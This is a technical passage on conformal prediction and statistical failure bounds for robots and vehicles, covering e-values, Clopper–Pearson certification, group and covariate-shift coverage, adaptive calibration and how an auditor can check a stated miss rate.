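An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose mean is at most one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, use one that compares the new score with the average of all the scores:

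E = Sₙ₊₁ / [(S₁ + … + Sₙ₊₁)/(n + 1)].

The scores must be non-negative, and larger scores must mean worse predictions. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable and each is divided by their average, the resulting ratios all have the same expected value. The ratios always add up to n + 1, so that expected value is one.

The region at level δ contains every outcome for which E would be below 1/δ. A miss therefore happens exactly when E ≥ 1/δ. Now let the level be a random quantity D, chosen in any way from the data. If there is a miss, then 1/D ≤ E. If there is none, the ratio below is zero, which is also at most E. In both cases,

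(1 if there is a miss, 0 otherwise)/D ≤ E.

Taking the mean of both sides shows that the expected ratio of the miss indicator to the chosen level D is at most one. If D is a constant δ, multiplying by δ gives the ordinary guarantee that the miss rate is at most δ.

In other words, a miss at a stated level of 1% counts as 100 and a miss at 20% counts as 5, and the average count per prediction must not exceed one. This is weaker than a fixed level because it does not limit the miss rate separately for each stated level. Suppose a system states 1% in half of its cases and 20% in the other half. The inequality alone would allow it to miss 2% of the cases marked 1% if it missed none of the others, or 40% of the cases marked 20% if it missed none of those marked 1%. In the second case, the overall miss rate would be 20%, although the average stated level is 10.5%.

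Ordinary conformal prediction does not meet even this weaker condition. For the teams that switched between 5% and 10%, the expected ratio is 1.14. A developer who tries more levels can raise it, but with 19 walks it cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6.

The flexibility of e-values makes the regions larger. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* rearranges the condition E < 1/δ into

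score < (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/((n + 1)δ − 1), for δ > 1/(n + 1).

*Backward Conformal Prediction* describes the resulting guarantee as possibly "slightly conservative", but for distances it can be much more conservative. The 19 errors from the pedestrian example add up to 10.8 m, so at δ = 0.10 the radius is 10.8 m, compared with 1.21 m for split conformal prediction. The radius is larger because this e-value uses the average of the scores instead of their ranks.

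Using the fourth power of each distance as the score makes the radius much smaller. This leaves the ranks unchanged but makes the average depend mostly on the largest errors. The radius at δ = 0.10 drops from 10.8 m to 1.87 m. For 1,000 exponential errors with a mean of 0.3 m, the radius at δ = 0.05 drops from 6.1 m to about 1.4 m, close to the DKW radius in the table. The designer has to choose the power before seeing the calibration scores, since the proof allows only the level to depend on them.

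A robot could use this to adjust its level to the space available. The delivery robot described earlier could pass between two people if the radius was at most 1.4 m. With fourth powers and the same 19 walks, a circle with that radius has a level of 21% for each person. The robot's planner could then compare that level with the risk of waiting. But the 21% is valid only in the sense of the expected ratio, so the miss rate when the robot meets such a gap may be higher than 21%.

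E-values also let a developer decide when to stop collecting data. Gauthier and colleagues consider batches that arrive one after another. The batches may come from different distributions, as long as the cases within each batch are exchangeable given the earlier batches. They multiply the e-values of successive batches. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. In a test on handwritten characters, with each of 50 writers as a batch and δ = 0.15, coverage was 94% when 85% was required. Some of the regions contained all 62 possible characters and so gave no information.

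### Fixing the length of the list

A doctor may have time to consider only three or four diagnoses. Gauthier and colleagues therefore fix the maximum number of labels instead of the level. For each new case, their method finds the smallest level at which the region stays within that limit, and reports that level with the labels. The level is larger for more difficult cases.

They tested this on the same handwritten digits and letters, using a network that classified 87.6% of them correctly. In each of 100 trials, they drew 2,000 calibration images and one new image, and searched levels from 1% to 30% in steps of one percentage point. For one image, a limit of five labels gave a reported level of 7%. With limits of three and five labels, coverage over the 100 trials was at least one minus the average reported level.

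That last relation is an approximation, which Gauthier and colleagues derive for levels that vary little around their mean. *Beyond Procedure* (2026), a paper on fairness in conformal prediction, restates it as a guarantee, but the example of the system with levels of 1% and 20% shows that the relation does not follow from the expected ratio alone.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* lets the limit depend on the case and estimates the average level in advance. It treats each calibration case in turn as the new one, computes the level that the remaining cases would give, and averages the n results. A hospital can use this average to estimate roughly what level to expect with lists of three diagnoses, but not the probability that a particular patient's list is wrong.

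### Letting the level vary from case to case

A hard limit on length treats every case alike, even when a fourth label would greatly reduce the level. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* trains a small neural network to balance the two. The network receives the sum of the calibration scores and the scores of all possible labels for the new image, and outputs a level. Training minimizes the average of

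list length + λ × level,

where a larger λ favours smaller levels and longer lists. The training examples come from the calibration set, again by treating each case in turn as the new one. A search over λ then finds the value that gives a chosen average length.

The main experiment used photographs from ten classes, an image classifier with 91.1% accuracy and only 100 calibration images. The table gives average list lengths over five calibration sets. The fixed-level methods used the average level the network chose.

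| Method | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values, level chosen for each image | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| E-values, one fixed level | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| Ordinary conformal prediction, same fixed level | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

Choosing the level for each image shortened the e-value lists by 4% to 15%, but this is modest compared with the variation between calibration sets. At λ = 50, for example, the standard deviations were 0.19 and 0.29. Ordinary conformal prediction gave the shortest lists throughout, partly because it returned some empty ones. The comparison keeps the average stated level equal, but not the actual miss rate, so some of the extra length of the e-value lists probably reflects higher coverage.

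The search for λ worked well in one example. With a target of two labels per list, it stopped at an average of 2.00 on the calibration images, and the average on 100 new images was 2.07.

This kind of policy would do little for the pedestrian circle. When the score is plain distance, the radius depends only on the calibration errors and the level, so information about the individual pedestrian doesn't help the network choose the level. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* also acknowledges that a developer with earlier predictions can learn a good level from them and then use ordinary conformal prediction, which may be preferable. For a car maker with years of recorded drives, this means choosing δ on separate data.

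### Reading the level off a test

In certification, the system is fixed and a test determines the level. An engineer runs a controller N times, counts k failures and wants an upper limit on its true failure probability q. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability q, the number of failures has a binomial distribution.

The standard solution is the bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its one-sided form, which Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply to robot simulations, is the largest u for which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least β. For k < N, it solves

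Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) uⁱ(1 − u)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β.

If every run fails, u = 1. If none fails, u = 1 − β^(1/N), which for β = 0.05 is about 3/N.

The bound depends on the data, but it is wrong with probability at most β. Let q be the true failure probability, and let c be the largest number of failures for which the bound is below q. The bound is wrong only when the test produces c or fewer failures. By the definition of the bound, this happens with probability below β.

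### Coppola and Mazo's objection

Several robotics papers derive such limits from conformal prediction. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, check a neural network that predicts the starting states from which a controller can prevent vehicles from colliding. They sample N states that the network classifies as safe, simulate each one and count the failures, k. They then run conformal prediction at the level (k + 1)/(N + 1) and apply the Beta law of coverage to the result.

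Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that computing the level from the observed failures, as Lin and Bansal do, gives no valid safety guarantee, because the theorem behind a calibration-conditional guarantee requires a level fixed in advance. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial confidence intervals such as Clopper and Pearson's.

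Their argument uses a test with two runs, where a failed run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0. The conformal region for a third run is then either "safe" or "safe or failed". At a level of 2/3, the region is "safe" unless both runs failed. By the theorem, for any limit e, the region has coverage of at least 1 − e with probability at least e² over tests. For e = 0.9, coverage is at least 10% in at least 81% of tests.

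Suppose the true failure probability is 95%. The region "safe" then has coverage of only 5%, which is too low. The region "safe or failed" always has full coverage, and it appears in 0.95² ≈ 90% of tests. The theorem holds, but only because most tests give a region that rules nothing out. If one run fails and the other doesn't, the region is "safe", and an engineer might conclude with 81% confidence that the failure probability is at most 90%, when it is actually 95%. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem describes how often the region has enough coverage, not how likely the system is to fail.

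They are right that one cannot simply insert the observed k into a theorem about fixed levels, but their example does not show that the resulting number is wrong. For one failure in two runs and β = 0.19, the Clopper–Pearson bound solves 1 − u² = 0.19, which also gives u = 0.9. The recommended method therefore leads to the same false conclusion in this test. That is acceptable because a bound with 81% confidence may be wrong in up to 19% of tests. If the true failure probability is 95%, the bound is wrong whenever at least one run succeeds, which happens in about 10% of tests.

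The two methods also give the same valid limit in general, because the condition that Lin and Bansal derive from the Beta law has the same binomial sum as the Clopper–Pearson formula. The conformal derivation can also be corrected. As before, let c be the largest number of failures for which the bound u(c) is below the true q, and apply the theorem at the fixed level (c + 1)/(N + 1). The region is "safe" exactly when the test has c or fewer failures, and its coverage of 1 − q is then below 1 − u(c). The theorem limits the probability of this shortfall to β. The shortfall occurs in exactly the tests where the reported bound is wrong, so the bound is valid.

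Vincent and colleagues had connected conformal methods with the Clopper–Pearson bound, and Coppola and Mazo say they have disproved the connection. But the repair suggests they ruled out only the shortcut of treating the observed count as fixed. Neither of the criticised groups appears to have published a reply.

### The same question for a highway safety filter

In November 2025, nine months after Coppola and Mazo published their note, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) reused Lin and Bansal's derivation in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* without citing the note. They simulated a car overtaking another while a third approached from the opposite direction. The basic controller ignored both other vehicles and broke the safety rules in 46% of 50 runs. A safety filter takes over when a learned estimate of future safety, lowered by a conformal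 margin, falls to zero or below. Used individually, five separately trained filters reduced the violation rate to between 2% and 22%, and a combination of all five reduced it to 4%.

To certify a filter, Tabbara and colleagues count k failures in N fresh runs, set δ = (k + 1)/(N + 1), and conclude that the probability of staying safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Their proof also shows that a new run is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), which is 1 − δ.

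If such a test gave the combined filter's result of two violations in 50 runs, the simple statement would give a failure limit of 3/51, or 5.9%, and the Clopper–Pearson bound for β = 0.05 would be 12.1%. The 5% point of the Beta curve is a safety probability of 87.9%, which corresponds to the same 12.1% failure limit. The table shows how the two limits differ for other results.

| Failures | Runs | (k + 1)/(N + 1) | Clopper–Pearson, β = 0.05 |
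|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 50 | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4.1% | 5.2% |

Coppola and Mazo's warning therefore applies to the 5.9%, which is not a confidence limit for this filter. A filter with a true failure probability of 6% would have two or fewer failures in 42% of such tests, and (k + 1)/(N + 1) would then be too low. The 12.1% limit is valid, although the paper's proof doesn't establish it. The filter has one fixed failure probability, and the Beta curve shows how precisely the test has estimated it, not how it varies.

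For very large tests, the distinction hardly matters. In an example from Lin and Bansal with 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples, the level (k + 1)/(N + 1) is 0.0199%, and the Clopper–Pearson bound with 90% confidence is 0.0208%.

The 5.9% still has the weaker guarantee of an e-value. If a failed run has score 1 and a safe run has score 0, the e-value for a new run is (N + 1)/(k + 1) if it fails and zero if it doesn't. The expected ratio of the failure indicator to the stated level is therefore at most one. The average of (k + 1)/(N + 1) over many tests is also never below the true failure probability. Coppola and Mazo left open whether another form of conformal prediction could be used for certification. E-values provide one, but a regulator who must approve a single filter would still want the 12.1%.

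### Testing several systems and keeping the best

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the engineer chose the system before the test. If the engineer tests five filters and certifies the one with the fewest failures, luck in the test influences the choice, as it did for the teams that reported 5%. Vincent and colleagues show that comparing several controllers requires a correction for the number of candidates. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) applies the same union-bound correction when certifying rules for clinical decisions. It checks each of M candidate rules on the whole population and on G patient groups, so each check gets an exception probability of β/(M(1 + G)). The developer may then use the same data to pick the most useful rule without losing the safety guarantee, but that guarantee does not cover the rule's measured usefulness.

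The best of the five highway filters had one violation in 50 runs. On its own, that result would give a bound of 9.1%. Dividing β = 0.05 by five raises the bound to 12.6%. Alternatively, the engineer could run the chosen filter another 50 times and use only those results.

Lin and Bansal face a larger version of this problem because they compare many candidate safe regions to find a large one with a low enough failure limit. In their vehicle example, accepting some failures increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safety fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so even after a search through a million candidates, the union bound would keep the chance of a false certificate below one in a billion. Simulation can easily produce enough samples for such a small β, but an engineer who tests real vehicles would usually have to keep the list of candidates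 short.

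## Does the level hold for hard cases and changed conditions?

Suppose that 95% of a car's forecasts are made in easy conditions, where 1% of pedestrians leave their circles, and 5% are made in rain at night, where 81% leave them. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 81% = 5%. The car meets a δ of 5% exactly, although its circles are nearly useless in rain at night. If a wet winter raises the share of forecasts made in those conditions to 20%, the overall miss rate rises to 17%.

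Marques and Berenson measured a similar gap for a simulated robot that drives over normal and slippery ground. They calibrated a single threshold so that 90% of regions would contain the robot's next position and velocity. On four maps, the regions contained them in 100% of cases on normal ground but in only 62% to 72% on slippery ground. The typical region on normal ground also had 40 to 53 times the necessary volume.

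### Why no method covers every kind of case

Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − δ for every input, where the input is everything the forecaster knows about a case. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) restate the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. If inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees this coverage without such assumptions must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

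The reason, as with the camera fault described earlier, is that calibration data can't rule out something they almost never contain. For any input x and any outcome y, however implausible, we can imagine a second world that differs from the real one only for inputs extremely close to x, where the outcome is always y. If those inputs are rare enough, the data will almost always be the same in both worlds, and so will the region at x. In the second world, that region must contain y with probability at least 1 − δ, so it must do so in the real world too. Since this holds for every y, the region becomes infinite. Predicting a mean or median instead of a single outcome doesn't help, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for both.

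Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to coverage in every group that makes up at least a share g of all cases. A designer can meet it by running ordinary conformal prediction at the level δg, because even if all the misses fall into one such group, its miss rate is at most δg/g = δ. For δ = 5% and g = 5%, the level is 0.25%, which requires 399 calibration cases.

This makes the regions very large, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. With continuous inputs, no two cases share the same input, so nobody can rule out that the exact input determines the outcome. If it does, some group of inputs contains all the misses.

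In the night-rain example, suppose that errors are exponentially distributed and the common circle has a radius of 1 m. Errors in night rain must then be about 22 times as large on average as in easy conditions. Setting the failure probability to 0.25% would give every pedestrian a circle with a radius of 14.2 m, in any weather.

### Separate calibration for named groups

A designer who knows which groups matter can calibrate each one separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. It limits the miss rate within each group to δ, averaged over calibration sets and new cases from that group. In the example, the radius falls to 0.65 m in easy conditions and stays at 14.2 m in night rain. A car can hardly move with circles of 14 m, but only a better forecaster would make them smaller.

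Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. If night rain makes up 5% of recordings, a team needs about 380 recordings to get the minimum of 19 in night rain, nearly as many as the 399 for the strict common level. A group that makes up 0.1% of recordings needs about 19,000 recordings. Separate calibration therefore saves little data here, but it gives smaller circles in easy conditions. The strict common level also protects groups that nobody identified in advance, provided they are large enough.

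Marques and Berenson let an algorithm find the groups. They compress each camera image into six numbers, add the robot's velocity and planned action, and train a decision tree to separate cases with large errors from cases with small ones. Each branch must contain at least 300 of the cases used to build the tree. They calibrate every branch on separate data. Coverage on slippery ground rose to between 91% and 94%, and the regions were at most about 15% larger than the best possible ones. The calibration data came from other maps that looked similar, so the robot did not have to explore the new map first. This works only if ice is equally slippery everywhere and the robot has driven on some before.

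### Overlapping groups

A pedestrian may be elderly, in the rain and near a school all at once, and separate calibration can't handle groups that overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the constant C with a threshold that depends on the input:

1. Choose d features of the input, such as one yes-or-no indicator for each group. The threshold will be a weighted sum of them.
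2. For a new case and a candidate outcome, compute the score and add it to the calibration scores.
3. Fit the threshold to all n + 1 scores by minimizing a loss that charges 1 − δ for each metre by which a score exceeds the threshold, and δ for each metre by which it falls short.
4. Put the outcome in the region if its score is at most the fitted threshold.

If the only feature is a constant, this is split conformal prediction. If the features mark groups, the best fit to all n + 1 cases puts a share δ of each group's cases above the threshold, apart from cases that lie exactly on it. The fit includes the new case and treats it like the others, so its chance of a miss, given its group, is at most δ.

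If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage in a group exceeds 1 − δ by at most K/((n + 1)p), where K is the number of groups, n is the number of cases and p is the group's share. With ten groups, a share of 5% and 999 cases, this bound is 20 percentage points. That is uninformative when the target is 95%, because coverage can exceed the target by at most 5 points anyway. Reducing the bound to one point takes about 20,000 cases. The lower limit on coverage holds for any n.

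Gibbs and colleagues average over calibration sets. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, asks about the one set in hand. Duchi fits the same kind of threshold without adding the new case, which is much easier to compute, and shows that with high probability, coverage in every group falls short by at most a constant times

√(δ(1 − δ) · d · ln n / (n · p)),

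where p is the group's share. This rate is the best possible, but the constant is unspecified, so an engineer cannot use the formula to certify a system. It also gives little comfort at realistic sizes. For δ = 5%, ten groups, p = 5% and n = 10,000, the expression is 9 percentage points before the constant. Calibrated separately, the same group would have about 500 cases, and its coverage would typically vary by about one point. For groups that do not overlap, separate calibration is the better choice.

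In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the simpler fit's prediction regions missed the true outcome noticeably more often than the target rate when there were only 10 or 20 calibration cases per feature. The regions from their own method missed at close to the target rate.

Some dangerous groups of cases depend on the outcome. For example, a car can't know that a pedestrian will be one who suddenly steps into the road until it happens. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group coverage to groups defined by inputs and outcomes together. Its error bound is divided by the group's share of all cases, so the guarantee is weakest for rare events like this one.

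### When only the inputs change

Coverage in each group also protects against a change in how common each group is. If the miss rate is at most 5% in easy conditions and at most 5% in night rain, it is at most 5% for any mix of the two. Gibbs and colleagues' theorem covers, at once, every reweighting of the inputs that their chosen features can express. Choosing the features is difficult because, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, the relevant class of shifts is usually unknown. That paper had to use general-purpose functions to test the method on two image datasets with realistic shifts.

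A designer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for that change by weighting each calibration case by how common its input is in operation relative to calibration. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) showed how to use such weights in conformal prediction. C becomes the smallest score at which the weighted share of cases reaches 1 − δ, where the new case is included with its own weight and an infinite score. This limits the average miss rate in the new conditions to δ, provided that errors for a given input are distributed as before.

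When night rain rises from 5% to 20% of forecasts, each rainy calibration case gets a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of 0.84. The table compares the results for the exponential errors above, ignoring sampling error.

| Method | Radius, easy conditions | Radius, night rain | Miss rate in night rain | Overall miss rate at 20% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle at 5% | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 81% | 17% |
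| One circle at 0.25% | 14.2 m | 14.2 m | 5% | 1% |
| Separate calibration | 0.65 m | 14.2 m | 5% | 5% |
| One circle, reweighted | 6.6 m | 6.6 m | 25% | 5% |

Reweighting restores the average, but a quarter of pedestrians in night rain still leave their circles.

Large weights also reduce the effective amount of data. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of cases in operation, so its weight is about 21. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight. In this example, that discards about 95% of the data, and because the selection is random, two analysts with the same data can get different regions. The 2026 paper keeps every case with its weight and shows that the loss of effective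 data depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the largest weights. That average is 5.2 here, so for a guarantee about one calibration set, the effective number of cases is about a fifth of the actual number.

The weights are usually estimates. Lei and Candès showed that errors in the weights lower coverage by at most half their average absolute size. If the designer expects 10% night rain and gets 20%, coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points. In the example, the miss rate would be 10% instead of 5%, a loss of 5 points. The method does not apply to snow that never occurred during calibration, because no finite weight exists for it.

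### Calibrating for a worst case

Robust calibration can be used when the designer can bound how much conditions will change but doesn't know how they will change. The designer picks a distance ρ and enlarges C until the miss rate is at most δ under every distribution within ρ of the calibration data. The designer must therefore choose ρ as well as δ, and cannot get ρ from the calibration data because it depends on conditions that have not yet occurred.

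The meaning of ρ depends on how the designer measures distance. One measure, total variation, is the largest change in the probability of any event. With this measure, a shift of size ρ can raise the miss rate by at most ρ, so running at the level δ − ρ is enough. If the share of night rain may rise from 5% to 6%, ρ is one percentage point and the designer runs at 4%. If it may rise to 20%, ρ is 15 points, which exceeds δ, so the region becomes infinite. Reweighting handled the same change with a circle of 6.6 m because it used the fact that only night rain became more common.

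Another option is to let every outcome move by up to ρ metres, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) do in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. With plain distance as the score, the new threshold is C + ρ, so allowing half a metre increases the radius of the 19-walk circle from 1.64 m to 2.14 m.

### Adjusting the level during operation

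Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. The system checks after each forecast whether it missed, and corrects the level it uses for the next one:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The next region constant is the (1 − δₜ₊₁)-quantile of past errors. With δ = γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 4.75 percentage points and a correct region raises it by 0.25. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, put this rule into a planner for a drone that dodges a flying frisbee.

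Adding up the corrections over T forecasts gives

(number of misses)/T = δ + (δ₁ − δ_{T+1})/(γT).

When the level is zero or below, the region is infinite and the next forecast cannot miss, so the level can't fall below −γ. The number of misses is therefore at most δT + δ₁/γ + 1, however the pedestrians move. A car that makes ten forecasts a second and starts at δ₁ = 0.05 can miss at most 32 times in the first minute, or 5.3% of its forecasts.

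The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, so misses can come in runs. A rule that returned an infinite region 95 times and then an empty one five times would also average 5% misses. More realistically, suppose the car makes 180 easy forecasts in a row without a miss. The level climbs from 5% to 50%, and the radius shrinks to the median of the stored errors. If a pedestrian then behaves unexpectedly, the car can miss 11 times in a row before its region becomes infinite. Those misses last 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 m. With γ = 0.005, the level would have climbed only to 9.5%, but each miss would lower it by less than half a percentage point, so a run could last 20 forecasts.

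For a vehicle, such runs of misses matter more than the average, because they occur when conditions change and the car most needs its margin. The rule reacts only after the misses have happened. The bound on the number of misses is always above one, however small δ is, so an adaptive method can't guarantee a journey free of misses, unlike the planner that divides δ by the number of steps. Some misses are inevitable under an adaptive method because the level can't exceed 1 + γ. The car in the example must have at least 10 in the first minute, even in perfectly predictable traffic.

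Forecasts further ahead pose another problem because the car can't check them until later. Dixit and colleagues compare each new position with the forecast made several steps earlier, but their guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead.

### A cap on the adaptive region

A region that becomes infinite after a few misses is of little use to a planner. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) limit the region's size. Their robots use a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change after an action. The model represents each moment as a latent state, a list of numbers computed from camera images. As in the highway example, a safety filter takes over when the learned safety value of the predicted state is too low.

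Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next images, and use adaptive conformal inference to set a radius for this error. The safety filter acts on the lowest safety value within that radius. To cap the radius, they first find, for each recorded trajectory, the error that a fraction α_traj of its steps exceed. They then apply split conformal prediction to these errors at level α_cal to get the largest radius allowed.

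The combined guarantee has three levels. With probability at least 1 − α_cal over calibration sets and new journeys, the share of steps with an error outside the radius is at most

δ + α_traj + (max(δ, 1 − δ) + γ)/(γT).

On a real robot arm, Cao and Bansal used δ = 0.2, α_traj = α_cal = 0.25 and γ = 0.05, with 15 steps a second. For ten-second runs, the theorem guarantees that in at least 75% of them, the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of steps. That bound is too weak to support a safety claim, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

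The tests provide better evidence for the filter. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. An earlier filter relied on disagreement among several predictors, but they all made the same mistake, so it did not react and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the rise in prediction error and steered the car away in time. The robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In replays of failed attempts with delayed camera images, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, however, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, although it often left the task unfinished.

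The cap depends on new journeys being exchangeable with the recorded ones. Cao and Bansal note that the filter can break this assumption because its interventions lead the robot into situations that the recordings may not contain.

### When the planner changes how people move

The same problem affects Lindemann and colleagues' planner, whose guarantee assumes that the car does not influence pedestrians. If calibration allows smaller circles, the car drives faster and closer to pedestrians, they react, and the forecast errors no longer resemble those in the calibration set. Recalibrating on the new behaviour changes the circles again, which changes how the car drives.

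Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat each change of plan as a shift of limited size and apply robust calibration to it:

1. Start with a radius r large enough to be safe whatever the car does, and compute a plan.
2. Carry out the plan many times and record how the pedestrians move.
3. Calibrate on these recordings to get q, the radius that would be right if the plan stayed the same.
4. Choose a new radius r′ that also allows for the pedestrians' reaction to the next plan: r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.
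5. Compute a new plan with radius r′ and return to step 2.

The constant κ says how far pedestrians may move in response when the radius changes by one metre. It combines the effect of the radius on the plan with the effect of the plan on the pedestrians. If q is smaller than r and κ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies step 4 is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a test with drones, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. After a few more rounds, the radius settled at about 1 m.

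In each round, the method keeps the chance that a run breaks the safety rule at or below δ, with probability at least 1 − β over that round's recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested it in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with δ = 0.1, β = 0.05 and 1,000 runs per round. The simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, but they deliberately used a forecaster that did not account for this. The radius settled at about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout. When the planner recalibrated without the allowance for reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. When they calibrated only once, which gave a radius of 0.54 m, coverage collapsed and did not recover.

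The drone test is less convincing because no method had a collision, even those without the allowance. The five other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The test also used κ = 0.6, so the theorem that the radius converges does not apply, since it requires κ < 1/3. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrated each of the five drones separately and used the largest radius, so that safety would hold for all of them at once. With a δ of 10% for each drone, the union bound allows at least one drone to fall outside its prediction region in up to 50% of runs.

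On real roads, collecting enough data would be difficult because every planner update would require hundreds of new crossings. With β = 0.05 per round, the union bound on the probability of at least one unsafe round also reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so there is no theoretical guarantee that every round is safe.

The guarantee also assumes that a small change in the car's controls produces a proportionally small change in how people move, with a sensitivity, κ, that holds for every pedestrian. But someone waiting at the kerb may cross if the car slows slightly and stay put if it doesn't, which can shift that person's position by several metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that engineers can estimate κ from data, though recordings that contain no such decision would give far too low an estimate.

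## How can an auditor check the stated level?

An audit starts with the wording of the claim, because "a failure probability of 5%" can describe very different systems. If a car makes 20 forecasts while crossing a junction, 5% per forecast allows an average of one miss per crossing, whereas 5% per crossing allows misses in only one crossing out of 20. The developer's written justification for δ should already state which unit the level applies to, what counts as a miss, and who approved the level and when. Before testing anything, the auditor should ask for a dated record of that approval and for answers to three more questions:

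- Does the guarantee average over calibration sets, or does it hold for the one set in hand, and with what β?
- Which roads, weather, speeds and sensors does it cover?
- Do pedestrians the detector never found count as misses?

### Recomputing the region constant

The auditor then asks for the calibration scores and repeats the calculation. For the 19 pedestrian errors and δ = 0.05, the rank is 19 and C is 1.64 m. A programmer can easily get this wrong by passing the scores and 0.95 to a standard quantile function. The default in the numerical library NumPy interpolates between neighbouring scores and returns 1.25 m. This is only slightly above the 10% radius of 1.21 m, so the average miss rate would be close to 10%.

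An auditor can catch other mistakes by running the calibration cases through the deployed software. With 1,000 cases, δ = 0.05 and no ties, exactly 49 outcomes should fall outside their regions. Any other number means the deployed software computes its forecasts, scores or regions differently from the calibration script, perhaps because someone updated the network after calibration.

The calibration data must also have played no part in training. Even if the file names are separate, frames from one journey may be in both sets, or the developer may have used the calibration set to decide when to stop training. Fresh data can reveal such leaks. With 1,000 calibration scores and 1,000 fresh ones, about half of the fresh scores should exceed the calibration median, give or take 4 percentage points. If 60% do, either the forecaster has learned from the calibration cases or conditions have changed.

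Finally, the auditor compares the code with the proof. In the CARLA test, for instance, the planner divided δ by 30 although each mission had 60 steps. The auditor should also check what the code does when the rank exceeds n, when the planner finds no path, and when a case has missing data. If the software silently drops difficult cases before scoring them, the reported coverage will be higher than the actual coverage.

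### Testing on fresh cases

Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 independent fresh cases to test a δ of 0.05. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the number of misses K has a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6.9, and

P(K ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖ¹⁰⁰⁰ (1000 choose i) 0.05ⁱ 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ.

A system that just meets its stated level has a 5.1% chance of at least 62 misses and a 3.9% chance of at least 63. An auditor who accepts at most a 5% chance of rejecting such a system therefore rejects at 63 misses or more. A system with a true miss rate of 7% has an 82% chance of at least 63 misses in the same test, so it would pass nearly one time in five.

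Passing this test only means that the auditor found no strong evidence of a violation. The auditor can confirm with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% only if the system has at most 38 misses.

| True miss rate | Chance of at most 62 misses (no violation found) | Chance of at most 38 misses (limit confirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | nearly 100% | 94% |
| 4% | nearly 100% | 41% |
| 5% | 96% | 4% |
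| 6% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 7% | 18% | nearly 0% |

For a safety-critical system, a regulator would probably want the stricter test, because it requires the developer to supply the evidence. To pass, the developer needs either a failure probability well below the limit or more test cases.

The right threshold also depends on the type of guarantee. With 999 calibration cases, a correctly calibrated region has a true miss rate of 5% on average, but the rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About one in ten correctly calibrated regions would therefore have 63 or more misses in the test. An auditor checking whether the developer carried out the marginal procedure correctly should reject only at 68 or more misses. If the developer claims that this particular region has a miss rate of at most 5%, the threshold should be 63.

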